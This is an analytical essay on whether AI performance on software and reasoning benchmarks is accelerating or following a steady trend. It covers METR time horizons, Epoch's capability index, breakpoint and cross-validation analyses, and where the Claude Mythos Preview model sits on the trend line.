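# Do AI gains on software tasks show acceleration or a continuing trend?

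## What the capability curves measure and what acceleration means

A capability curve plots AI models' performance on a test against their release dates. Researchers and forecasters use these curves to judge how fast AI is improving. The curves for programming and related work have risen steeply since about 2024, and the dispute is over whether progress is still getting faster or continuing at the same fast pace.

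Results for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, support both acceleration and a continuing trend. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many tests into one number per model, and Anthropic keeps a private version with its own tests. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on the private version. Outside estimates of its score on the public index put it on the existing trend.

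Oddly, both verdicts rest on the same data. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that the writer Ramez Naam had simply converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale, so that he could set Mythos Preview beside models from OpenAI and Google. As the blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, summarises the result, the new model broke the line of earlier Claude models, which had mostly trailed OpenAI's, and ended up narrowly ahead of the field. That is a jump for one company. It need not be a jump for the frontier, the best score that any AI model has reached up to a given date. (Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disputes that Naam's conversion means much.)

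The argument mostly concerns software-shaped tasks. A person can state such a task in text and files, a model does it through code, a terminal or calls to other tools, and anyone can check the result by running it. One example from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is to infer from sample files the rules that turn one data format into another, then write a Python script that applies them. This takes a skilled person 56 minutes. Another task, which takes about eight hours, is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a tool for testing trades run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions. Writing a good research paper is also done at a computer, but it isn't software-shaped because nobody can check the paper's quality by running a program.

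### Percentage scores

The simplest curve shows the percentage of tasks in a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, that models get right. This curve is S-shaped. While models are too weak for even the easy tasks, large improvements leave the score near zero. Once they reach the difficulty of most of the tasks, a small improvement lets them solve many more. Near the top, only the hardest tasks and any with wrong answer keys remain, so the score flattens however much the models improve.

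Scores that Epoch AI published for a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, show the effect. GPT-4o scored 6%, o1-preview 31%, o1 73% and GPT-5 87%. On the ECI, the same models score about 128, 135, 141 and 150. In percentage points, the gain from o1-preview to o1 was by far the largest, and progress slowed with GPT-5. On the ECI, the gain from o1-preview to o1 was slightly the smallest of the three, and the gain to GPT-5 was the largest.

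Some benchmarks also have much steeper S-curves than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, cautions against inferring acceleration when several benchmarks saturate (scores get too near the maximum to separate models) in quick succession. Those benchmarks may just have steep curves or be close together in difficulty.

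Saturation also leads researchers to replace each exhausted benchmark with a harder one, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, this leaves no basis for a long trend line. The time horizon and the ECI are two ways around this problem.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by the time it takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues, who developed the method there, assembled 170 tasks that ranged from one-second choices to 30-hour projects. They had people with relevant expertise attempt most of them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

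P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so a model should succeed half the time on tasks of length *h*.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2, so that one unit is one doubling of task length. The formula gives it a 65% chance of success on one-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. For its 80% horizon, σ must equal 0.8, which happens at *x* ≈ 1.39. At this β, that is 2.3 doublings below two hours, or 24 minutes. The model's horizon is therefore two hours or 24 minutes, depending on the reliability required. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, with 80% horizons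 four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If newer models have a different β, one horizon will rise faster than the other.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, though people often take it to mean that the model works for two hours. The model may finish in minutes. The horizon also depends on which humans are timed. When Kwa and colleagues tried real issues from their own code repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A horizon in maintainer hours would therefore be much shorter than one in contractor hours. But if the ratio were the same for tasks of every length, the doubling time (the time in which the frontier horizon doubles) would not change.

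### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI does without human times. Its formula has nearly the same form:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the benchmark's S-curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. METR's researchers know each task's difficulty before fitting the curve because they have timed people on it. Epoch's researchers start with only an incomplete table of scores and estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and steepness together. They can compare two models that never took the same test because other models took overlapping sets of tests.

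The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if every ability and difficulty rises by ten, or if they all double and the slopes halve. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale was defined by the freezing and boiling points of water. An ECI of 140 therefore means nothing by itself. Epoch AI advises readers to compare models with one another, or one slope with another, and notes that the scale has no maximum.

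On a given benchmark, equal steps on the index multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Five points multiply the odds by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI and about 1.5 on WeirdML. This doesn't settle whether going from 140 to 150 is as big an achievement as going from 100 to 110, and Epoch claims only that in theory it should be. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what a model can do. They chose one for simplicity, and individual scores deviate from the curve. On the mock AIME, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one index point higher, scored 31%.

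### Steady on which scale?

Suppose the frontier horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, and that each doubling adds five points to the ECI, roughly the ratio Epoch observed when it launched the index. The table below shows two years of this growth, along with the success rate on a fixed set of eight-hour tasks for models with the same β as the invented model above.

| Month | Horizon in hours | Doublings so far | Index points gained | Success on eight-hour tasks |
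|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 23% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 35% |
| 12 | 8 | 3 | 15 | 50% |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 65% |
| 20 | 32 | 5 | 25 | 77% |
| 24 | 64 | 6 | 30 | 86% |

Progress appears to accelerate sharply when measured in hours, with a gain of 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second. In doublings or index points, it follows a straight line. The success rate rises faster and faster until the end of the first year, then more and more slowly. All of these columns describe the same history, so whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used.

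From here on, steady progress means a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon or in index points, and acceleration means an upward bend away from that line. Some evidence supports this choice. Kwa and colleagues found that a two-parameter exponential fitted the horizons of frontier models from 2019 to 2025 with an R² of at least 0.96 (1 is a perfect fit), while straight lines in hours fitted badly. The two scales also roughly agree. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's horizon from its estimated ability with an R² of 0.85. That correlation could change, and a line might then stay straight on one scale and bend on the other.

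A trend with a constant doubling time is conventionally called "steady", but a firm that counts the hours of work it can hand over to a machine will correctly see ever faster change. Some of the disagreement about acceleration probably arises because some people measure growth in hours and others in doublings.

### Jumps, bends and rising slopes

A curve can depart from a straight line in several ways. In a level shift, progress jumps once and then continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate itself. With a continuously rising slope there is no particular date at which anything breaks, and each period simply brings a little more than the one before. Here are invented index scores for each, at four-month intervals:

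| Reading | Steady | Level shift | Slope change | Rising slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 2 | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| 3 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 141 |
| 4 | 145 | 155 | 150 | 148 |
| 5 | 150 | 160 | 160 | 156 |
| 6 | 155 | 165 | 170 | 165 |
| 7 | 160 | 170 | 180 | 175 |

The distinction matters a great deal for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues use the example of o1, which had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) was eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at their assumed doubling time of 218 days. If they had overestimated o1's horizon by a factor of two, the date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would make it 4.8 years later.

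Early on, though, a slope change and a level shift are easy to confuse. Ho and colleagues measure acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, where the trend changes, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. In their data, the break falls in April 2024 and the slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 a year in the paper's raw units, a ratio of 1.95. The same calculation on the first four readings in the table, with the break at the third, gives a ratio of 2 for the slope change and 3 for the level shift. A one-time jump therefore looks like the stronger acceleration until results from later models bring the ratio back down.

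Mythos Preview was in this position. Anthropic reported a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it placed the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind both figures. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but Mythos Preview is then the only later model, so it alone determines the second slope. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the trend would continue.

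The slope would rise if the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last. Those intervals (4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on) add up to 40 months, by which time the horizon would have passed every finite length. Kwa and colleagues don't regard this as absurd. An AI that could do everything human experts can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon by definition (though it would not be all-powerful), so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially before anyone built one. Todd reports that many people expect the curve to bend upward because a model with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks that take weeks should be able to manage tasks that take months as well. One of his readers disagreed, answering that a junior developer who handles multi-week features with little supervision can't necessarily lead a million-line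 project. A gently rising slope is very hard to see at first. In the table, it differs from steady progress by a single point at the third reading.

### Reasoning models and three readings of the record

Much of the argument depends on a change in how companies train their models. Older language models learned chiefly by predicting text, and they began their answers at once. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. It learns to do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was the first well-known example. In Epoch's data, the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 22% on the mock AIME when it answered directly and 58% when allowed 64,000 tokens (fragments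 of words) for thinking.

Every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and the time Ho and colleagues wrote was a reasoning model, although the bend in their data came some months before the first reasoning model. There is also reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce fast gains on software tasks in particular, since it needs a score for every attempt and running the code easily provides one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may explain why horizons have grown quickly since 2024. They thought it more likely that the faster growth would continue than that it would slow again, but they allowed that the training could be a one-time boost, with slower growth once developers had made the easy gains.

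People interpret this evidence in three ways. Some think the frontier trend steepened once, in 2024, and has followed a straight line since, with Mythos Preview reflecting either scatter around that line or Anthropic catching up. Others think the slope rose again in late 2025. A third group thinks the speed-up is limited to tasks whose correctness a program can check, in software, mathematics or elsewhere, and expects no such change in other work.

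## How to tell a change of slope from noise

The choice between these readings depends on whether recent models sit further from a straight line than models usually do. Releases never fall exactly on a line, because companies launch models at irregular intervals, some launches are better than others, and every score contains measurement error. Only about a dozen reasoning models have set records since September 2024, so a single unusual one can change the answer.

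### Slopes between two models

The quickest test compares the slope between two early models with the slope between two later ones. Here is that comparison for four OpenAI models, with the scores that Epoch AI gave them in its ECI data of 1 September 2026:

| Period | ECI at start | ECI at end | Years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 135.8 | 150.0 | 0.90 | 15.8 |
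| o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5 | 142.7 | 150.0 | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 150.0 | 161.7 | 0.71 | 16.5 |

Whether the pace appears to have changed after GPT-5 depends on which earlier model the comparison starts from. If it starts at o1-preview, the pace hardly changed, but if it starts three months later, at o1, the pace increased 1.4-fold. The pace after GPT-5 is the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes entirely from the estimate of the earlier pace.

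Epoch AI's line through all the record-setting reasoning models rises by 14 points a year. o1-preview is about 1.5 points below the line, o1 is about 1.6 points above it, and GPT-5 is almost exactly on it. When a slope is calculated from two models, an error in one model's score changes the slope by the size of the error divided by the time between the models. For o1 and GPT-5, which are 0.64 years apart, that is roughly 1.6 / 0.64, or 2.5 points a year. If they were five years apart, the same error would change the slope by only 0.3 points a year.

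The scores are themselves estimates, too. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, which by itself would allow any slope from about 12 to about 20 points a year up to GPT-5. (GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch defines its score as 150.)

### Fitting a line to all the points

A proper fit uses every model in the chosen set. The analyst has to settle two things beforehand, the scale and the set.

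Raw minutes or hours would make a poor scale for capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if capability were proportional to the time horizon in minutes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would exceed all earlier progress put together. According to the essay, the ECI isn't a true ruler either, because Epoch assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve, and other S-shaped curves could fit the scores just as well while spacing the models differently. But the broad picture, by the essay's own account, would stay much the same. The choice of curve could perhaps create or hide a small change of slope, but a doubling of the slope is harder to explain this way.

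Most analysts include only the models that set a record on release. This rule would drop o1-preview from the table above, because o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day, scored slightly higher (136.6). An analyst could instead include each company's main numbered releases, whether or not they set records, or plot the best score available on each day.

Least squares finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. On Epoch's values, the line through the six record-setters from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises by 14.0 points a year. The line through the eight from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, rises by 16.7 points a year, which would be a 1.2-fold acceleration. But given how far the models scatter around the two lines, the difference of 2.6 points has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2. A difference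 this large would not be unusual even if the pace had never changed.

Even a fit to all the points is sensitive to individual models. Without o1-mini, the first line's slope falls from 14.0 to 11.4 and the acceleration is nearly 1.5-fold again. In a short series, the models at either end affect the slope most.

The choice of GPT-5 as the dividing point is also a problem, because nothing in the data required it. An analyst who tries every model as the dividing point will usually find one that gives a larger change of slope, even if the underlying trend never changed.

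### Searching for a breakpoint

One response is to make the search explicit. Epoch AI did this for 17 record-setting models in data from December 2021 to December 2025, with the same kind of curve as Ho and colleagues, two lines that meet at a breakpoint:

ECI = a + b*t* + c × max(0, *t* − τ)

Here *t* is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope changes from b to b + c at τ. Epoch's analysts tried 5,000 dates for τ, fitted the other three numbers by least squares each time, and kept the date with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

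This bent line could hardly lose. A straight line is the special case where c is zero, so the bent line always fits at least as well. To make the contest fair, statisticians add a penalty for extra parameters. Two common versions are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

In both, *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of data points and *L* is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. A lower value indicates the better curve. In Epoch's data, the bend lowers −2 ln *L* by about 9.2, but it needs two more parameters (c and τ), which add 4 to AIC and, with 17 data points, about 5.7 to BIC. The bent line's AIC is therefore 5.2 lower than the straight line's, and its BIC is about 3.4 lower. Epoch converts these differences into odds of 13.5 to one and 5.7 to one in favour of the break.

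The evidence is decent, but probably weaker than those odds. Both criteria treat the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, although the analysts picked the best of 5,000 dates after seeing the data. Even when a series has no break, some date will give two slopes that fit noticeably better than one, so a penalty of 2 or 3 for the breakpoint is likely too small. Epoch also compared the two-slope model only with a straight line, and left a comparison with smooth exponential growth for later.

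To see how much the result depended on individual models, Epoch AI resampled the original dataset 2,000 times with replacement, so that some models appeared several times and others not at all. The bent line had a better AIC than the straight one in 90% of the samples and a better BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the slope ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size or date. Epoch also warns that several older scores are very uncertain. GPT-3.5, for example, has a score of 118.6 with an interval from 104 to 122.

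The whole interval for the breakpoint falls before the first reasoning model, as does the break that Ho and colleagues found. This is at least partly because the formula makes the two lines meet, so the fitted curve can't include a jump. On the September 2026 values, Epoch AI fits separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year respectively. The reasoning line is already 4.7 points higher on the day of o1-preview's release, and if extended backwards, it crosses the other line in about February 2024. When a jump and a steeper slope arrive together, a fit that allows only a change of slope tends to put the break several months early.

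### Predicting models that the curve has not seen

Penalties score a curve on the same data the analyst used to fit it. A stricter test is to fit the curve to the earlier models only and measure how far its predictions for the later ones miss. The analyst then adds the next model to the fit and repeats the test. Statisticians call this expanding-window cross-validation. A curve that has fitted noise in the earlier data will usually predict badly.

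Two straight-line forecasts on the ECI show how this works. In June 2024, the record-setters since GPT-4 were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A line through those five rises by 2.3 points a year. It predicts scores of 129.2 and 129.8 on the dates of o1-mini and o1, but the actual scores were 136.6 and 142.7. The root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) is 10.5 points. A line through the six reasoning models from o1-mini to GPT-5 predicts the four record-setters of the following six months with an error of 1.4 points, and it is slightly too high for all four.

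Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applied this procedure to four measures. The first was the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch built from several tests, including MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the mock AIME, by fitting the same kind of logistic formula to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. Epoch built the fourth similarly from WeirdML V2, after correcting for lucky guesses and for questions on which a perfect score is impossible.

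Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b*t* | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a change of slope, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | At most one change of slope |
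| Log-augmented line | a + *t*(b + c ln *t*) | A slope that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b*t* + c*t*² | A slope that rises at a constant rate |
| Power law | a + b(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | A rising slope, with *p* setting how fast |
| Exponential | a + be^(c*t*) | A slope that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(*t*₀ − *t*) | A slope that becomes infinite at the date *t*₀ |

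For the time horizon, which Epoch puts on a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve means that the number of doublings itself grows exponentially.

The choice of models could have decided the result, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a new record. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third used the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records, and a fourth joined successive records with sloping lines.

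The first training windows ended between January 2024 (for the time horizon) and January 2025 (for WeirdML V2), so that each curve started with at least four or five points. Epoch measured errors on the next point alone and on all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose the six-month figure in advance as its main result. Choosing in advance matters because an analyst with five error figures and eight curves could otherwise report whichever combination looked best.

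A single model might still determine which curve fits best. Epoch therefore removed each observation in turn (for the daily data, each continuous tenth of the series) and compared the curves again. Epoch also counted among the best any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns. It calls this an approximate way to see which curves are close to the best, and doesn't claim it is a formal significance test.

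### What Epoch found

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their line was roughly two to three times as steep. These broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

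This makes a constant pace since 2023 hard to defend on these three measures, but it doesn't show what shape the speed-up took. On any one measure, according to Epoch AI, several other curves that rise faster than a straight line also did well, so the study can't determine a growth rate. A pair of straight lines and a hyperbola give very different forecasts for 2028, though their forecasts six months ahead can be almost the same.

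The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures overlap. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons, FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and the mock AIME among the 59 benchmarks now used to calculate the ECI. An odd result on one of these four could therefore affect two of the study's measures.

Cross-validation doesn't protect against hindsight in the choice of candidates. By April 2026 it was widely known that reasoning models had been important, so the analysts knew where to split the series. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have known to split it there. The split describes the past sensibly, but its success is weaker evidence than if someone had proposed it before the first reasoning model came out.

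Epoch AI adds that the division between reasoning and other models isn't clear-cut. Within a few months, companies began to use more computing power for each answer, do more reinforcement learning, and train models to write out their reasoning, so the fit can't separate the effects of these changes. The three measures that show acceleration also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the result may not extend to other work.

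WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line predicting the data best and no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on settings like this test's, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools. The series also contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little for the method to detect a break.

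A different treatment of the benchmark shows that reasoning models can affect its results even when the overall trend has no break. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's developer, converts scores into time horizons using language models' estimates of how long a human AI researcher would need to reach them. A single exponential with a doubling time of 4.8 months fits the ten record-setting models from June 2023 to February 2026, but the values in the post's table show that growth was uneven. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon rose from 24 minutes to 1.9 hours, doubling about every five months. Then o1-preview more than tripled it, to 6.2 hours, in three months. From there to Claude Opus 4.6, at 37.7 hours, it doubled every six or seven months.

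Taken at face value, that is a level shift with no steeper slope after it. I wouldn't rely heavily on it, because language models estimated the human times and the interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 4 to 51 minutes. Still, it fits the developer's remark in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* that o1-preview and later reasoning models far surpassed the Claude models before them.

### Release schedules and catching up

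A bend can pass all these tests without reflecting a change in how fast AI is improving. One possible cause is the release schedule. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks.

Suppose AI companies' best internal system improves by 10 points a year. They release it every January for three years, at 100, 110 and 120 points, and from the third January onward they also release an update every seven weeks. The best public score averages 100 in the first year, 110 in the second, about 124 in the third and about 134 in the fourth. The gain rises to about 14 points in the third year, although the internal system improves at the same pace throughout. With annual releases, the public model is on average six months behind the internal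 one. Switching to more frequent releases removes most of that lag, but only once, so the gain returns to about 10 points in the fourth year.

Epoch's fourth way of preparing the data, which draws sloping lines between records, largely removes this effect. The 2024 break still appeared with that method, so the release schedule probably doesn't fully explain it.

More frequent releases can also lift the frontier a little through measurement error alone. If several models are equally good, the one with the largest upward error sets the record. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score from two equal models will be 0.8 points too high on average, and the best from ten will be 2.3 points too high. A series of numbered releases is less affected because it includes models that failed to set a record.

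A single company's curve can also steepen because the company is catching up with the frontier. The Epoch AI values put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.8 in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 144.4 that August, a pace of 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, a pace of 21 points a year from Opus 4.1, more than three times as fast. But GPT-5, released two days after Opus 4.1, was already at 150.0, and the frontier rose from there to Fable 5 at only 15 points a year. Anthropic's 18.1-point gain after Opus 4.1 therefore included 5.6 points of catching up with GPT-5.

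When a trend line is fitted to successive releases from several companies, a company that starts well behind the leaders and later catches up makes the line steeper. Only a line fitted to frontier models, meaning the best available when they were released, avoids this effect.

### When the ruler changes

A model's ECI can change even if nobody retests it. Because the scores are fitted jointly, new results for some models can shift the scores of others, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes. In the edition with data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points and GPT-5.2 had 152.0. By September 2026 they had 153.1 and 153.3, which reversed their order, and the slope from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro had fallen from 14.1 points a year to 10.9.

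Combining old scores from one edition with new scores from another can therefore make revisions look like acceleration. It's safer to take every point from the same edition. Even then, a cross-validation that simulates a forecast made in August 2025 uses scores that Epoch estimated later, partly from results that didn't exist at the time. Epoch also changed its estimation method in November 2026, moving the index to a Bayesian model that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

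A more serious worry is that the mix of benchmarks has changed along with the models. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do well. The S-curves of these newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the index has shifted towards the strengths of the newest models, those models will appear to improve faster than the old trend even if their general ability has grown steadily.

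The ECI formula should in principle prevent part of this, since it estimates a separate steepness for each benchmark. But that correction only works if all benchmarks follow the same logistic shape, which the essay calls doubtful. The essay describes a similar transition in METR's tests, where the horizon begins to rise faster at about the point when models have finished the very short tasks and start on the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, constant progress would look faster from that point on. The ECI and the time horizon would then both show acceleration in 2024 because they share a flaw.

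WeirdML V2 shows no break in its trend, which also fits this explanation, because it is a single benchmark with a shallow curve and its mix of old and new tests can't have shifted in the same way. The essay calls its case far from conclusive, which seems right, because Epoch's explanation (that reinforcement learning has concentrated on other kinds of task) predicts the same result. A fixed set of tasks that spans GPT-4 to the newest models, and that lets models use tools, could distinguish the two explanations. Epoch says the main limit on its study is the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of releases.

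## The case that progress has been steady since 2024

On this view, frontier progress sped up once, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and has continued at the same fast rate since. Its proponents accept that recent models are much better at coding, but say that steady progress at this rate already implies gains of that size. If the time horizon doubles every few months, each new generation of models will handle tasks that the last one couldn't, and each will feel to users like a sudden jump.

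### Two estimates from one index

Most of the evidence comes from two short analyses of the ECI by Epoch AI. The first searched for a breakpoint and reported a 90% acceleration in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Epoch also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, in October 2024. The second analysis fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models starts in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

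The break dates differ because only the April date came from a search. For the second analysis, Epoch's analysts classed every model up to and including GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every later model as reasoning. That sorting made the faster line start with o1-mini on 12 September 2024, so the second analysis is not evidence that the change came in September rather than April. The April date is probably a little early, because the search didn't allow for a jump.

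The earlier slopes differ because the two analyses cover different models. The first starts in December 2021 and includes older models with as few as three benchmark scores, although the index normally requires four. This added a very steep climb, from 104.0 for DeepMind's Gopher that month to 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022. GPT-4 reached 125.8 a year later, and then the frontier gained only 1.5 points in the 13 months to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The first analysis's slope of 8 points a year averages the rapid climb and the near standstill. The second analysis starts at GPT-4, so it leaves out the climb. It also continues the slower line to GPT-4.5, more than ten months past the break in the first analysis. Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 wouldn't substantially change the first analysis's conclusions.

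The non-reasoning models didn't improve evenly either. On the September 2026 values, they gained 1.4 points between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, a pace of 1.3 points a year. They then gained 10 points in less than eleven months, up to GPT-4.5, a pace of 11 points a year. Reasoning models therefore don't seem to account for all of the speed-up, which fits the April date. The intervals are wide (GPT-4's runs from 120.8 to 130.1), so measurement error may have made the early gain look smaller than it was. Whatever caused the 2024 speed-up, the case for steady progress depends on whether the faster pace has held.

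### How straight the line is

The 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 together gained almost 26 points, and none is more than 2.2 points from Epoch AI's line. The fit is close, but a line fitted to all the models will partly follow any late change in pace. A more informative test is to end the series at different dates and see whether the slope changes, as the table does with the September 2026 values.

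| Last record-setter included | Number of models | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 8 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 10 | 13.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 13 | 14.2 |

The rate of improvement fell in autumn 2025 and had recovered by the following summer. If it had doubled after Gemini 3 Pro, from 12.6 to 25.2 points a year, Fable 5 would have scored about 167 in June instead of 162.5.

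These numbers still offer slight evidence of acceleration. The line through the eight models up to Gemini 3 Pro is too low for all five later record-setters, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. But the line through the six models up to GPT-5 was slightly too high for the next four. Ending the earlier series a few months sooner or later changes whether the later models look fast or slow, so the errors probably reflect scatter more than a change of pace. With that much scatter, a modest acceleration could go undetected, but a doubling of the public frontier's pace before June 2026 would be hard to miss.

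Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases after Mythos Preview would also be above the ECI trend. The next two models to set a record, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5, were 1.6 and 0.5 points above Epoch's trend line. Older models have been as far from the line in either direction. The strongest models of July, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were about 2 points below it and set no record.

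### Placing Mythos Preview

Outsiders estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score from its score on Anthropic's private index, the AECI. The two indices have different zero points and units, so an analyst needs models scored on both to convert between them. Older Claude models have both scores, and a straight line fitted to those scores gives an approximate ECI score for any AECI score. Naam's conversion put Mythos Preview at about 161.

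Epoch AI's trend line was at about 159.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The model's estimated score of 161 is 1.5 points above the line, which is ordinary scatter, and GPT-5.5 Pro overtook it 16 days later with 161.7. Adding Mythos Preview to the series as a fourteenth record-setter would raise the slope by only about 0.2 points a year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, accordingly argued in May 2026 that Mythos Preview was close to trend.

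The true score may be even lower. Todd describes an error in Anthropic's scale that the conversion didn't fully correct. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI. Anthropic gave that score to the improved October 2024 version, which Epoch scores at 134.3.

Todd reports that this error made Anthropic's scores too high, even though it marks a better model down to 130. That could happen if GPT-5 kept its score of 150. The 15.7 points that separate the October Sonnet from GPT-5 on Epoch's scale would then become 20, stretching every distance by a factor of about 1.27. Models weaker than GPT-5 would score too low and stronger ones too high. If the conversion had not corrected for the error at all, a reported 161 would correspond to 150 + 11 / 1.27, or about 158.6. Naam's chart corrected for some of it, so on this reasoning the score should be between 158.6 and 161,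 a range that includes the trend line.

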